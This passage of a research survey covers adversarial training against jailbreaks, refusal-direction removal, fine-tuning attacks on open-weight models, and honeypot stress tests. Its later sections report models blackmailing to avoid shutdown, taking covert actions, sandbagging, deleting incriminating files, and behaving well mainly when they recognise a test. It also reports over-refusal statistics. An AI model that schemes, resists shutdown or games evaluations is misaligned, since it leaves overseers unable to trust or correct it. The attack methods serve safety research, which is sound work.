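| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 63.8% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 65.2% |

ReFAT did best against PAIR and lost little utility. But its largest advantage was against removal of the refusal direction, an attack that was used in its training and that users cannot carry out through prompts. The LAT row is also not directly comparable with the others, because Yu and colleagues used the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released but trained the other models themselves on a common dataset.

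Some GCG strings got past ReFAT by making the model answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from standard English instructions, and they suggest using more varied instructions.

### What latent training does to refusal

The earlier finding about a single refusal direction raised the question of whether training against latent attacks would spread refusal over more directions and so make it harder to remove. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected that it would, but found the opposite in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared the original Llama 2 chat model with separate versions trained on embedding attacks and on untargeted latent attacks. For each model, they measured how activations differed between 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

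| Model | Variation explained by the two main directions | Harmful requests refused after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 20.4% |
| Embedding attacks | 49% | 38.1% |
| Latent attacks | 74% | 16.9% |

Training with latent attacks concentrated refusal in fewer directions. The 95% confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap, so the difference could be chance, and latent training may not have made the model easier to attack. But it clearly didn't make the model harder to attack, whereas training with embedding attacks did. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama 3, where attacks that removed the refusal direction succeeded less often after CAT than after LAT.

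The refusal direction from the latent-trained model was also the most effective one for attacking all three models. Training against some edits to a model's activations can therefore leave it exposed to other edits, and perhaps give an attacker a better tool. This matters little for a chatbot that people reach only through text, but it matters more if the developer publishes the weights. The study covered a single model and examined refusal, a behaviour developers want to keep, so it can't show what happens to a harmful circuit.

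### Searching for varied failures

Chen, Wang and colleagues argued in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) that existing latent adversaries are too narrow. An adversary that aims at a fixed harmful answer or removes one refusal direction tends to produce one kind of failure, whereas typed jailbreaks produce many, including role-play, computer code and answers in other languages.

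Their adversary learns a set of edits to an early layer without using harmful answers as targets. For each edit, it computes the average shift the edit causes in a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. These shifts form the columns of a matrix C. The adversary maximises the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values, which rewards shifts that are both large and different from one another. For example, two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

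The table gives their results on Llama-3-8B. The first three columns are scores for how harmful the model's answers were, so lower is better. The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from the OR-Bench benchmark that the model refused.

| Training | GCG | TAP | Requests disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
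| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| ReFAT | 5.7 | 9.1 | 18.7 | 29.9% |
| Varied edits | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

Targeted LAT barely helped against requests disguised as code, and it nearly quadrupled over-refusal. The increase in over-refusal varied between models. On Mistral, targeted LAT raised it only from 1.2% to 4.7%, and the new method did little better, at 4.2%.

The over-refusal on Llama 3 is much higher than in earlier results. Sheshadri and colleagues' model answered 99.8% of simple harmless requests, and Yu and colleagues measured 98.0% for the same model on XSTest. Chen and colleagues trained their own version, which may explain some of the difference, and OR-Bench may be harder. Yu and colleagues also scored XSTest with models built to detect harmful answers, and those models could have missed refusals.

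To find out why varied edits helped, Chen and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The version trained on refusals without a latent attack fitted the training data fastest but was the most vulnerable. Training with a single targeted edit helped somewhat. Training with 64 edits, chosen to be as different as possible, worked much better and matched the full set of 512. They conclude that variety matters more than number. This is plausible, but they didn't test 64 similar edits, which would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of number.

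Varying the hidden activations may not make up for the narrow range of training prompts that Hu and colleagues criticised. Adversarially trained models can still comply with a harmful request that has been translated or put in the past tense. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, however, all of the latent methods reduced the harmfulness of answers to translated requests from 10.0 to between 3.5 and 4.6, so some protection against rewording does seem to carry over.

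He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to reduce the computation needed for latent training of language models used as classifiers. They estimated that an eight-step search takes about two-thirds of that computation. They ran the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, then applied the resulting edits to the full model. Together with an update method that takes less computation, this saved 29.6% of the computation per step but moderately reduced robustness. This update method worked only in early or middle layers.

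*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) criticises LAT for needing more than 150,000 training examples and sometimes severely reducing utility. Its method trains on general personality traits instead of harmful requests, and reportedly achieves comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples.

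## Perturbed weights and models whose weights are public

An adversary that can change a network's weights can change anything the model does. This is one of the first attacks to expect when anyone can download the weights. Users who can reach a model only through a web page cannot carry it out, so a developer who trains such a model against it is hoping for some benefit other than stopping that attack.

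### Weight changes as a cure for overfitting

Adversarially trained image classifiers overfit badly. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, against the usual attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. By the end, its accuracy under attack was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. With ordinary training and no attacks, the gap is less than 10 points.

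Wu and colleagues then measured how the loss under attack changed when they moved the weights slightly in random directions. Before overfitting began, the loss hardly changed. As the network overfitted, the same moves raised the loss more and more steeply. Training methods that overfitted less also produced flatter losses. To make the loss flat directly, the team added a second adversary, which alters the weights:

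$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

Here θ_l is the weights in layer l, v_l is the adversary's change to them, and γ limits the size of that change. The pixel adversary chooses a separate δ for each picture, but the weight adversary must choose a single v that raises the average loss over the whole batch.

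In each update, PGD perturbs the images, and the weight adversary then takes one gradient step to raise the batch's average loss. The developer computes a training update for the altered network, removes the weight perturbation v, and applies the update to the original weights. This method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), adds about 8% to training time.

The budget is relative to each layer's norm, so with γ = 0.005, a layer's weights can change by at most 0.5% of their norm. A fixed limit would make little sense because layers differ in scale. In many networks, a developer could multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing the network's outputs.

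The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy without and with AWP for four of the five training methods that Wu and colleagues tested.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.1% → 85.6% | 52.6% → 54.0% |
| TRADES | 84.7% → 85.4% | 53.1% → 56.2% |
| Pre-training on other pictures | 87.9% → 88.3% | 54.9% → 57.4% |
| Extra unlabelled pictures | 89.7% → 88.3% | 59.5% → 60.1% |

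AWP improved robustness to pixel attacks with all five methods, by 0.5 to 3.1 points, and had little effect on ordinary accuracy, even though its weight adversary represents no real attacker.

Stopping training early provides part of the benefit of adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). In a smaller network trained without AWP, accuracy under attack peaked at 52.8% and fell to 44.4% by the end of training. AWP raised the peak to 55.4%. Stopping at the original peak would give a developer 8.4 of the 11 percentage points by which AWP's peak exceeded the fully trained network.

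The adversary had to search for a harmful direction, because random weight changes had to be about 200 times larger to flatten the loss as much, and changes that large made the network too hard to train. The adversary's budget also had to stay small. At γ = 0.02, the loss was flattest but robustness fell. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found the same harm from large budgets, and suggests that resisting large weight changes takes up capacity the network needs for resisting pixel attacks. The paper attributes AWP's gain mainly to reduced overfitting.

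### Flat minima and the doubts about them

Foret, Kleiner and Neyshabur (2021), in *Sharpness-aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, used a similar adversary for ordinary training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. If g is the gradient of the loss and ρ is the largest allowed change, the worst nearby change is approximately

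$$v=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad\text{so}\qquad L(\theta+v)\approx L(\theta)+\rho\,\|g\|$$

A model with one weight could have two solutions, A and B. The loss is 50d² at a distance d from A and 0.1 + d² at a distance d from B. Ordinary training favors A, where the loss falls to zero. Within ρ = 0.1 of each solution, the worst loss is 0.5 for A and 0.11 for B, so SAM favors B.

B may also do better on new data. If the new data shift both valleys sideways by 0.1, the model's loss becomes 0.5 at A and 0.11 at B. This is the usual argument for flat minima, but it depends on how one measures distance. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 makes the loss 100 times less curved in the first layer's weights without changing the network's answers.

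AWP's relative budget accounts for this kind of rescaling. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) used a measure of sharpness that also accounts for it, and still found little support for the argument. Among 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, sharpness was either almost uncorrelated or negatively correlated with test error. In several experiments, sharper solutions did better on unfamiliar kinds of data.

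Later work disagrees about flatness. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can settle in a minimum that isn't flat and do worse on new data than plain gradient descent, even in convex problems, which are much simpler than neural networks. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines another measure that rescaling cannot change, and reports that it does track performance on new data. But its experiments use only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Andriushchenko and colleagues had criticised earlier studies for using small datasets.

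Wu and colleagues support AWP with a theoretical bound. Its main terms are the training error and the average rise in error when random noise alters the weights. AWP limits the largest rise, which also limits the average. But the bound doesn't explain why training on random changes, which targets the average directly, helped so little.

There is a more direct reason to expect some transfer from weight changes to input changes. For a single unit that computes w·x, any change δ to the input has the same effect as a change to the weights:

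$$w\cdot(x+\delta)=(w+v)\cdot x,\qquad v=\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\|x\|^2}\,x$$

For any change to a unit's input, some change to its weights has the same effect and is no larger in relative terms, so a unit that withstands every 1% change to its weights also withstands every 1% change to its input. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) found that SAM can improve robustness to input attacks even when the model is trained only on unaltered images.

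A full network is nonlinear, so the argument holds only in part. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) proves that flatness implies local but not global robustness. The doubts about flat minima make it harder to predict where else a weight adversary will help, but they don't invalidate AWP's measured gains.

### Unlearning that resists relearning

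Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used SAM to make unlearned language models more resistant to relearning. Their adversary makes a small weight change that undoes the forgetting as far as possible, and training then makes the model forget despite it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+v)\;+\;\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

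L_forget is high when the model still retains the unwanted material, and L_retain is high when it loses other knowledge. The team added SAM to negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model using the unwanted text as examples of bad answers. They also tried random weight changes and weight averaging, which combines the weights from several points in training and uses no adversary.

The table shows accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The last three columns show accuracy after the team retrained the model on 20 or 60 of the forgotten examples.

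| Training | MMLU | Before retraining | 20 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | 60 examples, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| NPO with random changes | 41% | 26% | 35% | 58% | 59% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 57% | 60% |

SAM slowed the recovery, whereas the latent attacks in the previous section mostly lowered the starting score. All four models here started at 26%, and one pass over 20 examples raised accuracy by 17 points without SAM and by 4 points with it. Against this weakest attack, weight averaging did almost as well as SAM and kept more utility. SAM was clearly better only when retraining lasted longer, and retraining on 60 examples removed most of its protection.

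Even without SAM, NPO left the model with an MMLU score of 44%, compared with about 57% for RMU. Adding SAM lowered the score by 2 more points. As with AWP, the perturbation budget could be neither too small nor too large, because ρ = 0.001 gave little protection and ρ = 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

The SAM model also kept its unlearning intact under GCG-style text attacks, which recovered a significant amount of knowledge from the plain NPO model. So this training could help even a model whose weights outsiders can't change. But training with random weight changes protected against the text attacks just as well, so a developer worried only about those attacks may not need the adversarial search.

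*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested a variant of SAM on image classifiers with three unlearning methods. The variant reduced the accuracy regained by relearning in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 0.1 to 6.3 points. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extended the approach to models that process both images and text, using it to remove hallucinations in a way meant to withstand relearning.

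### How release changes the threat model

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data without seeing its weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that customers can remove safeguards this way. With an open-weight model, whose weights are public, users can also edit the embeddings, activations and weights directly.

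Attackers with access to an open-weight model can therefore make the same embedding changes that served as an impossible adversary in jailbreak training. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) found that such attacks bypassed safety training more efficiently than text attacks or fine-tuning did, and that they extracted information that unlearning had supposedly deleted. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) reports that six common open-weight models are still vulnerable to even simple embedding attacks.

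Publishing the weights can also make real attackers stronger than a training adversary that was previously stronger than realistic. The adversary in CAT can move each embedding only a distance ε. Someone running the model on their own computer has no such limit, and can attack the embeddings, activations and weights together. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds that the developer can't filter the inputs or outputs of a copy running elsewhere.

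Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the same access as publishing them would. A company that keeps its weights secret might therefore train against weight attacks as insurance (as in the worked example with two rules) if theft is likely enough and the loss of utility is small enough.

### Simulating an attacker's fine-tuning

AWP and SAM take a single small step away from the current weights. A person with a downloaded model can take thousands of steps and move as far as they like. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for this by running simulated attacks during training. Their method, TAR (for "tampering attack resistance"), solves

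$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned the model, and L_TR is low if the safeguard still works. The two λs set the balance between resistance and utility.

The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method. Then, in each of 750 rounds, TAR copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It measures how much dangerous knowledge has returned and computes which weight changes would have reduced that return. TAR applies those changes to the original model, along with an update that preserves ordinary performance, and discards the copy.

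Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the outcome would mean tracing their influence through all 64 steps. TAR approximates this by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps and then quickly fell again. They got better results by training the model to spread its predictions evenly over possible next tokens after an attack, which eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step.

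The biology safeguard was tested on Llama-3-8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares the safeguard with RMU, which uses no simulated attacker.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hazardous biology before attacks | Average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed RMU but restored little knowledge to the TAR model on average. TAR also resisted the attacks in chemistry and cybersecurity, with scores of 27.1% and 28.6% afterward. Across the three subjects, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points.

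TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 72.5% of the time against the original model and 63.9% of the time against the TAR version. TAR also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3.

An average over 26 attacks also understates the danger, because a real attacker can try several and keep the one that works best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some learning rates and against methods that fine-tune only a small set of added parameters.

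### Why the protection did not last

Qi and colleagues retested the published TAR models. Changing only the random seeds in the original attacks sometimes raised accuracy on hazardous biology above 60%, close to the unprotected model's. Small, ordinary changes to the fine-tuning settings made the attacks more reliable. A second defence, RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise, failed in much the same way.

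For some attacks, TAR protected the model by making the attacker's training unstable at the start, and most of that protection disappeared once training became stable. The model had learned to disrupt particular kinds of fine-tuning and evidently still held much of the knowledge. Latent training raises a similar worry, that a model might hide a bad circuit from a weak Surgeon instead of losing it.

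Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had done more damage than the multiple-choice scores suggested. These are their results for the later of the two biology models:

| Measure | Original | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

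The model often wrote nonsense, even when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with more harmful requests than before, perhaps because the new training had weakened the effects of its earlier refusal training.

TAR therefore greatly reduced the model's utility by training it against an adversary that used too few fine-tuning methods. The simulated attackers did have full access to the weights, as a real attacker would. Tamirisa and colleagues had described their tests as extensive, and the tests did include attacks not used in TAR's training.

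Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard should withstand. They compare this to a safe's rating, which may certify that the safe will resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard that survives only accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning could still be useful if its developer describes it that way. The TAR paper originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, according to Qi and colleagues, but its revised version claims hundreds.

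### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

It is hard to extract knowledge from a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, without using any adversary. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which was about 8% of the documents. They removed all of these in the stricter version of the filter, but in the other version they used a small classifier to check some of them and returned the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated capabilities.

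The attack consisted of fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text related to the removed material. The filtered models resisted it far better than models protected after training, which typically fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the protections added after training but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

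O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it too expensive and delicate. Their main alternatives were circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, and circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. They describe the combination as similar to TAR except in how the attacker operates.

Ten thousand steps is a long attack by the standards of this research, but the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that it costs only about $200. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. The post adds that nobody has rigorously studied how the cost of removing a safeguard changes as models grow, which makes it hard to apply these results to much larger models.

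A filtered model could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained a paper with the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, and adding it to a filtered model also improved resistance to attacks on hidden activations. But every defence failed when the team fine-tuned a model and then gave it the relevant text.

Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer can't add it to a finished model. The experiments covered only factual knowledge in one field, so they don't show that filtering would stop a model from misusing general skills, such as programming, that it needs for ordinary work.

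### Tamper resistance in 2026

Researchers have responded to the problems with TAR partly by improving the tests. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of nine attacks on weights and activations and applies them to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. *TamperTest* measures a model throughout an attacker's fine-tuning instead of only before and after. This would distinguish a safeguard that fails after ten steps from one that lasts for most of the run, even if both fail by the end.

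*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because users can often manipulate prompts or internal activations with less effort. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that current safeguards leave harmful knowledge in the model, where simpler attacks can reach it, and reports better resistance after adding one of those attacks to training.

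That training removes the model's refusal direction, much as ReFAT does. Because people can carry out this attack on an open-weight model, the developer can justify including it without evidence of transfer. The remaining questions are whether the protection lasts and how much it reduces the model's utility.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) studies whether a developer can stop a released model from acquiring a particular capability when someone later trains it on new data, while keeping the model useful for other work. This is a harder goal than preserving refusals.

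A model that can't learn the forbidden material might still look it up, since developers increasingly connect language models to search tools. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), no tamper-resistant safeguard addressed this problem as of August 2026.

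## Contrived stress tests used as training data

An adversary can be unrealistically strong using only an ordinary prompt, without altering a model's embeddings, activations or weights, if the prompt describes a situation that will almost certainly never arise. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in 2025, gives an example. A model that manages sales is $200,000 short of a $12 million target, and its owner will replace it with another AI system if it misses. Colleagues urge it to do whatever it takes. It could record $450,000 of doubtful transactions, and nobody will audit its actions during a coming maintenance window. Each detail is plausible, but together they make the situation look designed to tempt the model.

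### Why developers build such scenarios

Researchers call a scenario like this a honeypot because it offers the model an easy chance to do something seriously wrong. It is a kind of stress test, a scenario built to bring out bad behaviour.

Developers build honeypots mainly because even a long run of tests on ordinary inputs can miss rare failures, as Hubinger's calculation showed. Ordinary use may also give a model few opportunities to misbehave. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI noted that models at the time had little opportunity to cause serious harm by deception, but expected this to change as people gave them longer and more important tasks.

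The best-known honeypots come from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). In one, an AI assistant at a fictional company can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an employee over an affair, and models from several companies often did so. Anthropic thought these exact scenarios were unlikely to occur, but expected similar ones to become more likely as companies deployed models more widely. A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's research blog adds that such tests are useful in practice because once researchers can point to an agent hiding a code change or altering records, developers can measure that failure and build safeguards against it.

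The arguments so far support using contrived scenarios as tests. A failure in a test is informative even if the scenario is far-fetched. Training on a scenario, unlike testing, changes the model's weights to make it behave better there. Under Hubinger's weighting by probability, a scenario that will hardly ever occur is worth training on only if doing so also improves behaviour in more likely ones. Training on a scenario also spoils it as a test, because good behaviour there may no longer predict good behaviour elsewhere.

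### What a contrived test can show

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) doubt that contrived scenarios reveal much about ordinary behaviour. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They compare research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes.

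A honeypot can show what a model is capable of, but not how often the model would behave that way in a less contrived situation. The blackmail scenario, for instance, ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

They also think that much of the alarm comes from the cover story. Researchers who tell a model to solve a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down may describe its wavering as resistance to shutdown. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, but nobody would see that as a threat to humanity.

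Summerfield and colleagues respond to the objection that worst cases matter even if they are rare, and that one example proves a failure possible. They give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One bad call can't show whether the player cheated or made a mistake, so an observer has to see whether it keeps happening. They also argue that high stakes don't justify a lower standard of evidence, because lowering it invites groupthink and could discredit the whole field.

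In practice, the two sides mostly answer different questions. Running a honeypot many times, alongside a control version without the temptation, can show that a failure is possible and what provokes it. To estimate the failure rate in deployment, a developer would also need to know how often such situations arise. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) follows this division, reserving stress tests for rare, severe failures and using conversations from real traffic to estimate how often ordinary ones happen.

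If misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is weak evidence about ordinary use, then so is the good behaviour that appears after a developer trains a model on such scenarios.

### The anti-scheming experiment

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran the most thorough experiment on this kind of training. They used o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before they act. As a proxy for scheming, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to the task.

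The training method, deliberative alignment, gives the model a written specification and teaches it to reason about the rules before acting. The main rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse and alert a human if it can't comply. The rules also allow no exceptions for unfamiliar situations.

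Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes the training scenarios as a narrow set in which the model has an incentive to break rules secretly. The 26 tests were much broader, with more than 180 environments in total, and different researchers built them independently of the training set. They included sabotage, deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) and cheating on how a task is scored, in settings from software engineering to games. Each test made covert behaviour useful without telling the model to be covert.

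| Measure | o3, before → after | o4-mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% → 0.4% | 8.7% → 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% → 4.5% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

A thirtyfold reduction on scenarios unlike the training set suggests that the models learned something more general than how to behave in a few staged situations.

Some serious failures remained. In some, the model took a covert action without considering the specification, and in others it considered the rules and broke them anyway. Very occasionally it invented a new principle or badly misrepresented an existing one.

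The researchers also tested whether the method could correct a model that already had a bad goal. They first trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the hidden goal, but further red teaming found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. Apollo Research points out that they had not taught this model to resist the anti-scheming training, as a real schemer might.

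Further training in skills such as coding slightly weakened the protection. Covert actions by the anti-scheming version of o4-mini rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%.

### How a model could learn the cues instead

The rise in reasoning about tests suggests a danger specific to contrived training data. Suppose every training scenario contains a temptation and signs that it was staged, such as a convenient gap in the audit logs. Training rewards the model each time it resists the temptation.

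At least two rules would earn the full reward: "don't misbehave" and "don't misbehave when the situation looks staged". Both fit the training data equally well, because every example that contains a temptation also looks staged. If the model already behaves better when it recognises a test, training may sharpen that recognition more easily than it changes how the model handles temptation in general. The model will then score perfectly on new tests that look staged in similar ways, but behave as before in real use.

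The result would resemble a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor in reverse, since the model would behave well only when it saw the trigger.

A simple formula shows how far this could mislead a developer. Let a be the share of test scenarios that the model recognises as tests, r its rate of misbehaviour in those, and u its rate in the rest. Then

$$\text{measured rate}=a\,r+(1-a)\,u$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises a tenth of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9%. If training raises recognition to nine-tenths and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1%, but the model still misbehaves in 10% of the situations that seem real to it.

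On the same assumptions, test recognition could explain the whole anti-scheming result, a fall in o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%, only if o3 recognised about 97% of the tests after training. It mentioned being tested in only 4.5% of samples. If it recognised the tests only in those samples, the rate would have fallen only to about 12.7%. So either the training improved the model's behaviour, or the model recognised nearly every test and almost never mentioned it.

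The researchers edited o3's chain of thought to remove or insert reasoning about being tested, then let the model continue. The model took covert actions more often without that reasoning and less often with it. OpenAI concluded that awareness of being tested might account for part of the improvement, and that models might scheme more in situations that seem real.

The best check on this was a set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where the usual deception is falsely claiming to have finished a task. Anti-scheming training lowered deception on this set from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of about 55%, compared with 97% on the staged tests. The gap is what one would expect if part of the improvement depended on the model recognising a test, but the two measurements used different methods, so it isn't a clean estimate of how much that recognition mattered. The reduction in representative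 conversations also shows that part of the improvement didn't depend on recognising a test.

### Training on scenarios like the tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of the danger in a released model. When Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from its honeypot suite, the model took deceptive actions only twice, but it also said much more often than earlier models that it seemed to be in a test. In scenarios run by AISI, it said so unprompted 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4.

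Anthropic expected this to be related to training scenarios it had added that broadly resembled some of the tests. The model had made similar comments during training, mostly in high-stakes scenarios about an agent's own conduct. In one, it wrote that the scenario was a test of whether it would falsify financial documents. Training was therefore rewarding good behaviour in responses that also identified the test, and a model trained this way could learn to rely on the cues.

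To see how much the good behaviour depended on recognition, Anthropic looked for directions in the model's hidden activations that represent ideas such as "this is a test" or "this is fictional". It then pushed the activations the opposite way while the model worked through 100 honeypots. These are the results:

| Model | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random directions suppressed | 0% |
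| Sonnet 4.5, test-related directions suppressed | 0–5% for most directions, at most 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4, unaltered | about 11% |

In the worst case, suppressing awareness brought back most of the misbehaviour of the older model, Sonnet 4. But that result is the highest from 14 directions, and with 100 prompts it will partly reflect luck. With most directions, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much less than Sonnet 4. The edits might also have caused misbehaviour by making the model reason less carefully, although the random directions caused none, which is evidence against this.

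In one example, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. It deleted them when a test-related direction was suppressed. This suggests that a model can be influenced by awareness it doesn't express, so counting mentions of tests, as in the o3 calculation, can miss some of that awareness.

Alexa Pan argued on the Alignment Forum that the model's awareness of being tested seemed to make it look better behaved than it was. Anthropic still considered the model generally safe. Anthropic's less obvious tests had consistently not triggered this awareness, and staff who used early versions for ordinary work saw no surprising difference from the model's behavior in tests.

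An experiment by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, is more relevant to transfer. They wrote tens of thousands of near-copies of Anthropic's honeypots and trained Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three of the original honeypots, which involve blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

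| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, with responses that resist | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with responses that also give ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on plain demonstrations barely worked, even on tests that closely resembled them. Adding reasons to the demonstrations worked much better on those tests. But training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit that the training hadn't targeted. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model much less misaligned.

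This is the strongest evidence that the danger is real, but it doesn't establish the cause. The model may have learned to recognise staged scenarios, or it may have learned to behave well only in a narrow range of situations, and either would produce the same figures.

The same research found that Sonnet 4 relied on a different cue, the AI's name. In versions of a sabotage test, it misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour was partly tied to the character that safety training had given it.

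### Awareness without contrived training

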